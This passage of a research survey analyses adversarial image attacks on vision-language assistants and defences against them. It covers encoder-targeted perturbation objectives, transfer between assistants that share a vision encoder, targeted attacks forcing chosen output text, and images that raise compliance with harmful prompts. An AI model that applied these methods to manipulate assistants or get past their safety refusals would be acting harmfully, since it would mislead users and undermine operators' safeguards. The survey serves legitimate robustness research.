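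### PA-Attack and the meaning of 75.1%

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this method in *PA-Attack*. They justify attacking the encoder by pointing to LLaVA, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL, which pair a shared type of vision encoder with different language models (Vicuna, Yi and DeepSeek). However, their main experiments cover two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, both built on Vicuna, and OpenFlamingo-9B. They did not attack Yi-VL or DeepSeek-VL, so they tested a narrower range of language models than their justification covers.

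PA-Attack maximises

(1/N) Σⱼ wⱼ [ −cos(vⱼ, v′ⱼ) + λ cos(v′ⱼ, pⱼ) ]

The first cosine moves each of the N patch vectors away from its clean value, as in VEAttack. The second moves it toward a prototype p, the average features of a group of similar pictures. Mei and colleagues sorted 3,000 photographs into 20 such groups and, for each image under attack, chose the prototype least like it. They found that without a prototype to guide it, the search concentrated on a few patches and left many details of the picture readable.

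The weights wⱼ direct the limited budget toward the patches that contribute most to the encoder's summary vector, according to its attention scores. These scores shift toward the background during the attack, so PA-Attack runs in two stages and recalculates the weights on the partly altered image.

PA-Attack's refinements matter less than access to the encoder. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, with a budget of 4/255 and the same number of steps, the plain patch-vector attack reduced scores by 94.8% on COCO captions, 77.9% on TextVQA (questions about text in pictures) and 48.8% on VQAv2 (general questions). The full PA-Attack reduced them by 96.5%, 86.3% and 56.4%. Prototypes made from scanned documents worked almost as well as those made from everyday photographs.

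Mei and colleagues report their results as a score reduction rate:

SRR = 1 − (score under attack / score on clean pictures)

They calculate it for each benchmark and average the results. The table gives the figures for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 at 2/255, a change of less than 1% of the colour range.

| Benchmark | Task | Clean score | Score under PA-Attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | captions | 115.5 | 6.1 | 94.7% |
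| Flickr30k | captions | 77.5 | 4.7 | 93.9% |
| TextVQA | questions about text in the picture | 37.1 | 8.3 | 77.6% |
| VQAv2 | general questions | 74.5 | 33.9 | 54.5% |
| POPE | whether an object is present | 84.5 | 29.6 | 65.0% |

These five reductions average 77.1%. The 75.1% in the paper's abstract is the average over all three assistants at 4/255. At 2/255, that average is 72.6%.

A 75% reduction means that the assistants lost three quarters of their benchmark points on average, not that the attack fooled three images in four. Benchmarks differ in how many points an assistant can earn without a usable picture. A caption about the wrong object scores almost nothing, but an assistant can guess the colour of a banana without seeing it. OpenFlamingo's VQAv2 score fell from 48.5 to between 32.6 and 33.3 under three different encoder attacks at 4/255, which suggests that it can get about 33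 by guessing from the question. If so, its reduction on that benchmark could hardly exceed a third, however badly the attack damaged the features. OpenFlamingo's lower average reduction (63.4% at 2/255) is therefore weak evidence that it resists the attack better than LLaVA does.

Mei and colleagues ran an untargeted version of Zhao and colleagues' image-image objective, which works on the summary vector, directly on the victim's encoder. With a budget of 2/255, it reduced the smaller LLaVA-1.5's scores by 43.3% on average, compared with 65.2% for VEAttack. An attack on the summary vector can therefore do serious damage to LLaVA when the attacker uses LLaVA's encoder. This strengthens the explanation that the images in the 2023 study barely affected LLaVA because they were made with a different encoder, though those images were also meant to produce a chosen description, which is harder.

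In the same comparison, VT-Attack scored 31.6%, but Mei and colleagues ran it for 150 steps, while Wang and colleagues had used 1,000. The shorter run may explain some of PA-Attack's lead.

PA-Attack did much less damage to Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, two assistants with newer encoders. Their scores fell by 38.0% on average even at 8/255, whereas LLaVA-1.5's fell by 84.9% at that budget on a different set of tasks. On RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL's score fell only from 73.3 to 57.0. If Mei and colleagues computed the attack images on each victim's own encoder, as in their main experiments, access to the encoder does not guarantee a strong attack.

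### Why the language model does not repair the damage

Wang and colleagues concluded that none of the connectors could reconstruct the lost content. Developers train the projector, and sometimes the language model, on the features of ordinary pictures, so neither learns to recover a dog from features that no ordinary picture of a dog would produce. Some information about the dog may remain in the altered features, but in a form that the later parts cannot use.

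Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA kept much of its performance when they masked half of the patch vectors, because neighbouring patches carry overlapping information. Encoder attacks remove this redundancy by disturbing most of the vectors together, and VT-Attack's cluster term is designed to break up the groups of similar vectors that would otherwise compensate for one another.

The language model then writes an answer from the encoder's output. Under VT-Attack, LLaVA described a dog lying on the ground as "a person holding a cellphone" and a dessert as two people standing together. Other altered pictures produced strings of repeated words. Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives its own words lower probability. It rose from 1.7 to 4.5 for LLaVA and from 2.4 to 3.0 for BLIP-2. When the altered picture was in its input, LLaVA also failed on questions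 unrelated to the picture, such as "What is artificial intelligence?" Wang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's small linear projector makes it more sensitive than other assistants.

The same altered picture led different assistants to different wrong descriptions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the damaged features have no strong meaning of their own. The failure thus carries over to assistants that share the encoder, but no particular false content does, which would be a drawback for an attacker who wanted several assistants to repeat the same false statement.

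The language model can sometimes answer correctly without the image. Mei and colleagues report a case in which PA-Attack failed on a question about a zebra's colour because the language model's knowledge of zebras outweighed the altered features. This protects only answers that can be guessed without the image, and it would lead to a wrong answer if the zebra in the picture were painted blue.

### Spoiling an answer and choosing one

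In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026), Zini, Addad and Kapusta tested both goals on four newer open assistants, assuming that the attacker has full access to the victim's encoder. They measured the distance between features by mean squared error. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and, for the targeted attack, paired each with another image, chosen at random, whose features it was to imitate. A separate language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether the resulting descriptions matched.

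| Assistant | Encoder's share of all weights | Untargeted success, budget 0.05 | Targeted success, budget 0.05 | Targeted success, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

These budgets are fractions of the full colour range, so 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255. A person could probably notice some changes as large as 51/255, although Zini and colleagues call the changes imperceptible. The untargeted rates have no noise baseline. They would remain very high even if the judge counted noisy pictures as successes about as often as the manual grading of Otter did, which was in roughly one case in ten.

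Targeted success was much lower and varied widely, from about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to more than 45% on Granite-Vision. The attacker worked on the victim's own encoder, so differences between encoders cannot explain these failures. Either the search did not bring the features close enough to the target within its 50 steps, or the features came close and the language model still described something else, and the success rates alone cannot distinguish the two. Quadrupling the limit on pixel changes moved the targeted rate by less than five percentage points for three of the four assistants, so that limit does not seem to be the main obstacle.

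Attacking only the encoder also took much less computation. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds per image this way, while an attack through the whole assistant ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

They argue that an attacker could prepare images on a known open model and use them against any system with the same architecture or the same encoder. Their evidence applies only to systems with the same encoder weights, since a system with the same architecture may have separately trained weights. They also say that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model shares its encoder with the 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model would therefore have been a natural target for testing their claim, but they report no attack on it. They leave transfer between models to future work, so their results, like those of Wang and colleagues, don't estimate how well attacks transfer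 in general.

### Transfer between assistants in the CroPA reproduction

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, did test whether images made on one assistant worked on others. They reproduced CroPA, a 2024 attack that optimises an image through a whole assistant to work with many prompts. They then added a term, computed on the encoder alone, that pulls some of the encoder's internal vectors for the attack image toward those for a picture generated from the target text.

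Mittal and colleagues state that targeted transfer was notably higher between assistants with similar encoders, such as from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, and varied drastically otherwise. They published no table of targeted transfer, however, because they considered targeted rates unfair to compare across different architectures. Their figures for transfer are untargeted, with a budget of 16/255:

| Images made on | Shown to | CroPA | CroPA with the encoder term |
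|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| BLIP-2 | LLaVA | 30.4% | 53.3% |
| BLIP-2 | OpenFlamingo | 14.4% | 23.4% |
| InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | 22.9% | 49.0% |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 13.5% | 35.6% |
| InstructBLIP | OpenFlamingo | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| OpenFlamingo | InstructBLIP | 2.9% | 9.4% |

The rate is highest from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, which is consistent with the claim about similar encoders. The encoder term raised transfer for every pair, which suggests that disturbing the encoder helps an image work on other assistants.

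The absolute rates are harder to trust. The original CroPA paper reported 8% for transfer from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP and 6% for the reverse, possibly because it counted only answers that matched the target text. Some of the new rates for images made on OpenFlamingo are also lower than the 9% to 13% that small random noise produced on Otter, so the two studies must have counted errors differently.

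Transfer was also not consistently higher between assistants with matching encoders. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L for both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, yet images made on OpenFlamingo fooled LLaVA no more often than they fooled BLIP-2. Mittal and colleagues describe BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP as using similar CLIP ViT-L/14 encoders, while Wang and colleagues list EVA-CLIP for both. If Mittal and colleagues are right, all four assistants have closely related encoders, and something else must explain why transfer ranged from 9% to 69%. If Wang and colleagues are right, images made on BLIP-2, whose encoder differs from LLaVA's, fooled LLaVA five times as often as images made on OpenFlamingo, whose encoder matches LLaVA's.

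BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP share a Q-Former design as well as an encoder. CroPA optimises its images through the whole assistant, so they could exploit weaknesses in either part. The strong transfer between these two assistants therefore shows that the same images can fool closely related assistants, but it does not show that the shared encoder is the reason.

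## Changing the encoder while keeping the language model

Attacking one assistant before and after replacing only its vision encoder is a cleaner test than comparing related assistants such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Researchers looking for defences have run similar tests, and their results are also relevant to encoder reuse.

### How FARE retrains CLIP

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, wanted a CLIP image encoder that resists adversarial images and still fits the assistants already built on CLIP. Their method, FARE, starts from the published weights of CLIP ViT-L/14 and trains them further. Let f₀ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and f the copy in training. For each training picture I, the loss is

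max ‖ f(I + δ) − f₀(I) ‖² over every δ with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

In each training round, a ten-step attack searches for the alteration that moves the picture's features furthest from the original CLIP's features for the clean picture. Training then adjusts f to reduce that distance. A well-trained f gives an altered picture nearly the same features that the original CLIP gives the clean one.

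The loss also covers clean pictures, because δ = 0 is one of the permitted alterations. If the loss is low, f gives ordinary pictures features similar to those from f₀, so a projector trained on the original CLIP's features can still work with the new ones. Schlarmann and colleagues could therefore put FARE into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the projector or the language model.

An earlier method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, but its objective doesn't keep the features close to the original CLIP's. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the mean squared distance from the original features on 500 ImageNet pictures. Without an attack, the distance was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE. Under an attack with a budget of 4/255, it was 903.8 for the original CLIP and 81.9 for FARE.

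FARE needs no labels, and its two passes through ImageNet take about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues calculate the loss only on the encoder's summary vector, although LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Early experiments with all the vectors brought no improvement.

### Targeted attacks after the swap

To test the new encoder, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 with full access to the model, including whichever encoder it contained. They chose six target texts, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", and 25 pictures for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer contained the exact target text.

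All 150 attacks succeeded against the original CLIP encoder, even at 2/255. None succeeded against a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, at either 2/255 or 4/255, though zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Against a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, 2.0% of attacks succeeded at 4/255.

The result also depends on how many steps the attack runs. Schlarmann and colleagues' attacks on the original CLIP at 2/255 succeeded 100% of the time after 10,000 steps, but 59.3% of the time after 500. Attacks that use the encoder alone rarely make an assistant report chosen content, so the 100% success rate probably depended heavily on optimising through the language model as well, though replacing only the encoder still stopped the attacks.

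The swap also weakened images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With perturbations of up to 16/255, LLaVA with the original CLIP complied with 24 of 40 harmful prompts, compared with 12 when the image was clean. With FARE, it complied with 15 under attack and 13 when the image was clean. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate the protection.

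### One encoder, two language models

The untargeted results use CIDEr, a score for captions. Each test picture comes with five captions written by people, and CIDEr compares the model's caption with them by counting shared sequences of one to four words. Sequences that are rare across the dataset carry more weight, so "giraffe" counts for more than "in front of". In outline,

CIDEr(c) = k · (1/4) Σₙ (1/5) Σⱼ cos( hₙ(c), hₙ(rⱼ) )

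where hₙ lists the weighted counts of n-word sequences, r₁ to r₅ are the human captions and k is a scaling constant. The score is not a percentage. Good captioning models score above 100 on COCO, and a fluent caption about the wrong object scores close to zero.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Both use CLIP ViT-L/14, but they have different language models (Vicuna-7B and MPT-7B) and different connectors. The researchers made the attack images against one complete assistant using the original CLIP, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the other assistant's CIDEr scores for captioning those images, first with its original encoder and then with FARE.

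| Images made on | Shown to | Victim's encoder | Clean pictures | Transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | original CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 |
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | FARE | 102.4 | 108.8 |
| LLaVA | OpenFlamingo | original CLIP | 79.7 | 8.3 |
| LLaVA | OpenFlamingo | FARE | 74.1 | 75.7 |

When the source and victim models shared an encoder, the transferred images lowered LLaVA's score by 78% and OpenFlamingo's by 90%, even though their language models differed. When the victim used the FARE encoder instead, the images caused no visible drop. Scores were slightly higher than on clean images, probably because the clean score covers all the test images and the transfer score covers only a random 500.

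Schlarmann and colleagues infer that an attacker can reach any assistant with the same unprotected encoder, whatever its language model, including closed assistants. The table supports this across language models, at least for these two assistants. Extending it to a closed assistant also requires knowing that the assistant contains CLIP.

The lower half of the comparison is harder to interpret. FARE was fine-tuned from CLIP, so LLaVA with FARE counts as a matched victim under the definition of encoder reuse, but images made on CLIP failed against it. Deriving one encoder from another evidently does not guarantee transfer when the later training was meant to resist this kind of image. Because FARE was hardened in this way, the result is weak evidence about unhardened encoders. A victim with an ordinary encoder from another developer might be more vulnerable to these images than LLaVA with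 FARE, even though its encoder shares no weights with CLIP.

FARE's protection is also partial. When the attacker had full access to LLaVA with FARE, the COCO score at 4/255 fell from 102.4 to 40.9; with the original CLIP, it fell to 3.1. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to FARE's objective, which keeps features stable but does not preserve the match between image and text. They keep a similar feature term and add one that pulls the altered picture toward its own caption and away from others. Their encoder also works in LLaVA without retraining, and they report better results than FARE on captioning and question answering.

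### Eight encoders in LLaVA

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that an encoder cannot become very robust if its features have to stay close to CLIP's, as FARE requires. They drop that requirement, put various encoders into LLaVA-1.5, and train the projector and the language model, Vicuna-7B, for each one using the usual two-stage recipe.

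Three of the eight encoders are the original CLIP and two versions of it trained to resist attacks, FARE and Sim-CLIP, which Malik and colleagues retrained for 336-pixel images. The fourth is a smaller Vision Transformer trained to resist attacks using only ImageNet. The other four, AdvXL-H, AdvXL-G, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, belong to the AdvXL family, which another team trained against adversarial images on a huge collection of image–caption pairs. Only AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G then had further training on ImageNet.

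The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO under attacks through the complete assistant with a budget of 8/255. The "ensemble" attack repeats the search against several of the human captions, then puts extra effort into the pictures that survive. It is called an ensemble because it combines several rounds of attack on one assistant, not several surrogates.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | 8/255, single attack | 8/255, ensemble attack | Share of clean score kept under ensemble |
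|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 6.34 | 1.63 | 1% |
| FARE | 108.69 | 48.55 | 17.91 | 16% |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.80 | 38.06 | 14.96 | 14% |
| ViT-B/16, hardened on ImageNet | 77.31 | 29.34 | 11.34 | 15% |
| AdvXL-H | 106.33 | 70.91 | 43.90 | 41% |
| AdvXL-G | 108.42 | 72.16 | 45.30 | 42% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 80.96 | 53.14 | 44% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.66 | 87.79 | 57.23 | 47% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the most useful comparison because it has the same size and architecture as CLIP ViT-L/14. The assistant built on it described clean pictures about as well as the one built on CLIP, and it kept 44% of its score while the CLIP version kept 1%. Size therefore doesn't explain the difference. The ImageNet-only encoder did poorly even on clean pictures, which Malik and colleagues take as a sign that an encoder needs to learn robustness from images and text together.

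Replacing CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L lowered accuracy on TextVQA, which tests questions about text in pictures, from 42.86 to 38.98. Replacing it with FARE lowered accuracy to 31.0.

In a smaller test with 25 pictures and three target texts, targeted attacks on the CLIP version succeeded almost every time. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255, but the attacks largely succeeded at 8/255, twice its training budget. The assistant built on AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks. FARE's perfect record in the earlier study thus held only for budgets no larger than its training budget.

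These results are all white-box, because the attacker optimised each image against the same assistant that then captioned it. They indicate how much the encoder matters to an attacker who has the victim's weights, but they don't measure whether an image made on one encoder works on another.

### The transfer grid

For that, Malik and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA built with four of the encoders. They attacked each version and tested the resulting images on all four. They fine-tuned the whole language model for each encoder, whereas for the previous table they had trained only a small set of added weights. The four language models therefore all started as Vicuna-7B but ended up somewhat different.

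The table shows CIDEr scores on COCO at 8/255. Each percentage is the drop from that victim's clean score. Malik and colleagues list clean scores separately for assistants trained in the same way.

| Images made on LLaVA with | Shown to CLIP version (clean 126.49) | FARE version (clean 117.94) | AdvXL-H version (clean 108.43) | AdvXL-G version (clean 110.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.95 (98% lost) | 114.07 (3%) | 108.35 (0%) | 109.75 (1%) |
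| FARE | 44.90 (65%) | 19.13 (84%) | 105.25 (3%) | 104.55 (5%) |
| AdvXL-H | 111.79 (12%) | 96.62 (18%) | 44.13 (59%) | 95.12 (14%) |
| AdvXL-G | 113.79 (10%) | 100.19 (15%) | 93.09 (14%) | 46.57 (58%) |

Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on the vision encoder. They describe transfer as high among CLIP-based encoders, strong within the AdvXL family, and limited between the two groups, even though the language model is the same.

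The results support the last part better than the first two. Attacks transferred well between CLIP and FARE in only one direction. Images made on FARE lowered the CLIP version's score by 65%, while images made on CLIP lowered the FARE version's score by 3%. A plausible reason is that FARE's training removed the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit in CLIP, while an alteration strong enough to change FARE's features also changes those of CLIP, the less robust encoder it was derived from.

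Images made against either AdvXL version caused a 14% loss in the other, no more than the 15% and 18% they caused in the FARE version. The results on VQAv2, the general questions, give slightly more support to the claim that attacks transfer better within a family. AdvXL images lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 5.8 points for the other AdvXL version, 3.4 to 4.1 for the FARE version and 2.2 to 4.7 for the CLIP version. Transfer within the family does not look strong on either task.

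### How far the grid separates reuse from general transfer

The CLIP column comes closest to a controlled experiment on reuse, because the victim stays the same and only the surrogate changes. The loss was 98% when the images came from the victim itself, 65% when they came from a fine-tuned relative of its encoder, and 10% to 12% when they came from separately trained encoders. On this one victim, the loss was nearly nine tenths smaller when the attacker had no related encoder than when the attacker used the victim itself.

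Weak surrogates could produce the same pattern, but AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G don't look weak. Images made on them did more damage to other victims than images made on CLIP or FARE, except for FARE's effect on its parent CLIP. AdvXL images reduced the other versions' performance by 10% to 18%, compared with 0% to 3% for CLIP images and 3% to 5% for FARE images shown to the AdvXL versions.

The losses also depend on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, images from either AdvXL encoder lower the CLIP version's score by only 3%, while FARE images still lower it by 30%. The grid has no scores for random noise, so the attack may not have caused some of these small losses.

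A larger difficulty is that three of the four encoders were trained to resist adversarial images. When CLIP images fail on FARE and AdvXL, the cause may be the victims' hardening more than their differences from CLIP, so the CLIP row can't show how well such images would work on an ordinary encoder like InternViT. In the CLIP column, the victim is ordinary but every other surrogate is hardened. An attacker who works on a hardened encoder can't rely on the faint patterns that fool ordinary ones, and has to change something closer to the visible content. Such images might transfer better than ordinary adversarial images, since any encoder should respond to that kind of change, or worse, since they don't exploit weaknesses that ordinary encoders share.

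The grid doesn't include a pair of ordinary encoders that different teams trained separately. It also leaves out AdvXLCLIP-L, the strongest encoder of CLIP's size.

The shared language model seems to contribute little to the attack. Malik and colleagues optimised the images through the whole assistant, so the images could have exploited weaknesses in Vicuna as well as in the encoder. If Vicuna's weaknesses had mattered much, images made on the CLIP version should have damaged the other versions too, but they barely did. The evidence is weaker for the AdvXL images. When the encoder is robust, the optimisation may rely more on the language model's weaknesses, which could explain part of the 10% to 18% loss on other versions.

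Malik and colleagues also tested transfer with images made on five public encoders at once, including CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP, another image-text encoder. At 16/255, the AdvXLCLIP assistants named the main object correctly 10% to 12% more often than the closest robust competitors. This result is again about the robustness of hardened victims, and because the surrogates included CLIP itself, the effect of encoder reuse can't be separated from general transfer.

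### Where the damage sits

Several other experiments by Malik and colleagues keep the vulnerable encoder and change something else. In one, they left CLIP frozen and trained the projector and language model on adversarial images to teach them to cope with corrupted features. But the average caption score under the ensemble attack at 8/255 fell from 1.09 to zero, and the score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8. The same training with AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5, and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%.

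LLaVA was also tested with two encoders at once. With AdvXL-G alone, its COCO score at 8/255 was 75.58. Adding the original CLIP lowered the score to 10.88, close to the 8.36 for CLIP alone. The language model still received AdvXL-G's much less damaged features, but the assistant was nearly as easy to attack as with CLIP alone. A builder who adds a robust encoder without removing the weak one should not expect much protection from a white-box attacker.

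Warning the model that the picture might contain an attack, or putting random text before the question, also helped only marginally with the original CLIP.

In the noise experiment, Malik and colleagues kept the assistant built on the original CLIP unchanged and added random noise to each adversarial picture at inference time, before it reached the encoder. The assistant's scores on these pictures rose from near zero to levels comparable with those of the robust models, and its scores on clean pictures fell only slightly. The 2023 study had also found that noise gradually disabled its adversarial images.

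To find out why, Malik and colleagues compared the features of each adversarial picture with those of its clean original, after the projector and before the language model. The cosine similarity was 0.53 without noise and rose to 0.71 as they added noise. For their most robust assistant, it stayed at about 0.95 throughout. Noise also moved the features of adversarial pictures much further than those of clean ones, which suggests that the attack had pushed the adversarial features into an unstable position.

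The language model was the same with and without noise, so the recovery must begin in the features it receives. This means that much of the damage occurs in the encoder or the projector, although a measurement taken after the projector cannot distinguish between them. The recovery is incomplete, since a similarity of 0.71 is well below the robust assistant's 0.95. Malik and colleagues also propose that noise pushes the features back toward the region that ordinary pictures occupy, which fits the measurements but is an interpretation of them.

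The noise defence held up against an attacker who knew the assistant would add noise and optimised the image over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues state that it does not protect against an attacker with full knowledge who adapts to the defence. They therefore present noise as a practical obstacle for attackers who can't see what the assistant's operator does to incoming images.

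## Assistants whose encoder differs from the attacker's

Malik and colleagues worked mostly with encoders trained to resist attacks, which few everyday assistants use. To learn how well attacks transfer between ordinary encoders, researchers have to compute attack images on one encoder and test them on assistants that use another.

Zhang and colleagues attacked six open assistants with images computed on CLIP ViT-L/14, and several commercial ones with a stronger method. Of the open assistants, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo reuse that encoder, while BLIP-2, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL do not.

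### Encoders rely on different parts of a picture

Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to differences in which image patches each model treats as important. They compared the top fifth of patches between pairs of models, using an overlap score that is about 0.111 for two random selections. SigLIP, which Google trained separately from CLIP, scored 0.156 with CLIP ViT-L/14. The two models shared about 27% of their top patches, compared with 20% expected by chance. SigLIP scored 0.095 with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, slightly below chance.

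CLIP-style training leaves room for such differences. It requires a picture's features to match its caption, but a picture usually offers several clues to its caption, and encoders with different patch sizes and training data can rely on different ones. An attacker who concentrates the perturbation on the patches that matter most to CLIP may therefore barely change the patches that matter most to the victim's encoder.

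The overlap in top patches does not explain why a shared encoder helps the attacker. LLaVA's top patches matched those of its own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, no better than chance, and the same was true of CLIP ViT-B/16 (0.109). Yet VT-Attack images fooled LLaVA 46.0% of the time when they were made with ViT-L/14 and 28.4% when they were made with ViT-B/16.

### What the Grounding-Driven Attack changes

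Grad-ECLIP, which scores each patch by how much it contributes to CLIP's match between the picture and a caption, was a better guide to the victim's important patches. Its map had an overlap of 0.223 with LLaVA's, meaning the two shared about 36% of their top patches. Hiding its top-scoring patches also removed more of the key words from an assistant's caption than hiding the same number of random patches.

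The Grounding-Driven Attack uses the map to divide the perturbation budget. A captioning model first describes the picture in a short sentence, and each pixel x then gets its own limit:

ε(x) = ε · [ r + (1 − r) · m(x) ]

Here m(x) is the pixel's relevance to the caption divided by the average relevance over the picture, and r is the share of the budget that the attack spreads evenly. With ε = 8/255 and r = 0.4, a pixel three times as relevant as the average may change by 17.6/255, and an irrelevant one by 3.2/255. (Zhang and colleagues give 0.2 as their default for r, but their main results are identical to those they list for 0.4.)

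The attack then solves

maximise [1 − cos(s′, t)] + [1 − cos(v′, v)] + (1/N) Σₙ averageᵢ [1 − cos(v′ᵢ, cₙ)]

The first term moves the altered picture's summary vector s′ away from the caption's features t. The second moves all the encoder's output vectors away from their clean values. The third uses the N noun phrases in the caption, such as "a brown dog". The attack finds the patches that belong to each phrase and moves their vectors v′ᵢ away from cₙ, the average clean vector for phrase n. VT-Attack has a similar set of terms, but it groups patches by how similar their vectors are, without using the caption's words.

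Most of the improvement over VT-Attack comes from the uneven budget. When Zhang and colleagues spread the budget evenly, their objective succeeded on 48.8% of images with LLaVA, 31.2% with Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% with InternVL3, against 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6% for VT-Attack. The uneven budget added between 5.8 and 7.8 points on each assistant. VT-Attack can't change any pixel by more than 8/255, so the two attacks don't work under the same limit. The pictures altered with the uneven budget looked no worse by LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference from the original, at 0.037 against 0.041 for VT-Attack.

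### The comparison on real figures

Zhang and colleagues also ran a caption-distance attack, which pushes the picture's features away from those of its caption, and Attack-Bard, which pushes them away from their original values. They built three variants of the caption-distance attack with techniques taken from attacks on image classifiers (TGR, PNA, and PNA with PatchOut). A separate multimodal model compared the original picture with the victim's caption for the altered one. The attack counted as a success if this model judged that the caption could not reasonably describe the original.

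The table gives success rates in percent at 8/255. The last column is the average rate for the two mismatched victims divided by the rate for LLaVA.

| Attack made on CLIP ViT-L/14 | LLaVA (matched) | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Mismatched average | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding-Driven Attack | 55.4 | 39.0 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 72% |
| VT-Attack | 46.0 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 68% |
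| Caption-distance attack | 41.8 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 58% |
| Attack-Bard | 38.4 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 64% |
| TGR | 35.6 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 65% |
| PNA | 22.6 | 22.6 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 92% |
| PNA with PatchOut | 17.6 | 19.0 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 92% |

For VT-Attack, 31.5 of the 46 points, or about two thirds, remain on assistants that do not contain CLIP. At face value, encoder reuse accounts for the other 14.5 points. Across the seven attacks, the share that remains ranges from 58% to 92%. The two highest values belong to the weakest attacks, which do little better on LLaVA than on other assistants, and the other five range from 58% to 72%.

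The share also grew as Zhang and colleagues strengthened their attack. It was 62% with only the term that moves the output vectors away from their clean values, and rose to 66% with the caption term, 68% with the noun phrases and 72% with the uneven budget. A stronger attack can therefore make the contribution of encoder reuse look smaller.

VT-Attack succeeded on 27.6% of images with BLIP-2 and 28.2% with Kimi-VL, two more assistants whose encoders differ from the attacker's. Including them slightly lowers the average for mismatched assistants to 29.7% and the share to 65%.

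The comparison changes a great deal with OpenFlamingo as the baseline. OpenFlamingo also reuses CLIP ViT-L/14, and VT-Attack fooled it on 99.8% of images. The success rate on the mismatched assistants is only 30% of that. The two matched assistants likely differ because one encoder is closer to the attacker's. OpenFlamingo contains the 224-pixel CLIP as OpenAI released it, while LLaVA-1.5 contains the fine-tuned 336-pixel version. If Zhang and colleagues computed the attack images on the 224-pixel model, OpenFlamingo used the same encoder as the attacker, while LLaVA-1.5 used a fine-tuned version on enlarged images.

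OpenFlamingo is also easy to confuse, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues included one attack that optimises images through the whole of BLIP-2, whose encoder neither LLaVA nor OpenFlamingo shares. It fooled OpenFlamingo 59.4% of the time, and LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL between 23.0% and 28.4%. Part of OpenFlamingo's 99.8% is therefore due to a weakness that images optimised on a different model can also exploit. The same attack fooled BLIP-2 84.4% of the time, about three times as often as those other four assistants, but for BLIP-2 the attacker had the connector and the language model as well as the encoder.

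### How many successes the attack did not cause

Zhang and colleagues ran no random-noise control and reported no captioning success rate for unaltered pictures. Two of their results suggest that the judge would have rejected roughly one caption in six without any attack. PNA with PatchOut had no visible effect on how well LLaVA's captions matched the original pictures according to CLIP (0.3153, against 0.3151 without an attack), but the judge still counted 17.6% of the images as successes. Images made on DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions, did not lower that match either, and the judge counted 16.0% to 19.6% of them as successes.

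That is enough to change the comparison. The next table uses PNA with PatchOut in place of the missing control. It omits OpenFlamingo because this weak attack clearly harmed its captions.

| Victim | PNA with PatchOut | VT-Attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (matched) | 17.6 | 46.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 19.0 | 31.4 | 12.4 |
| InternVL3 | 13.4 | 31.6 | 18.2 |
| BLIP-2 | 17.6 | 27.6 | 10.0 |
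| Kimi-VL | 20.6 | 28.2 | 7.6 |

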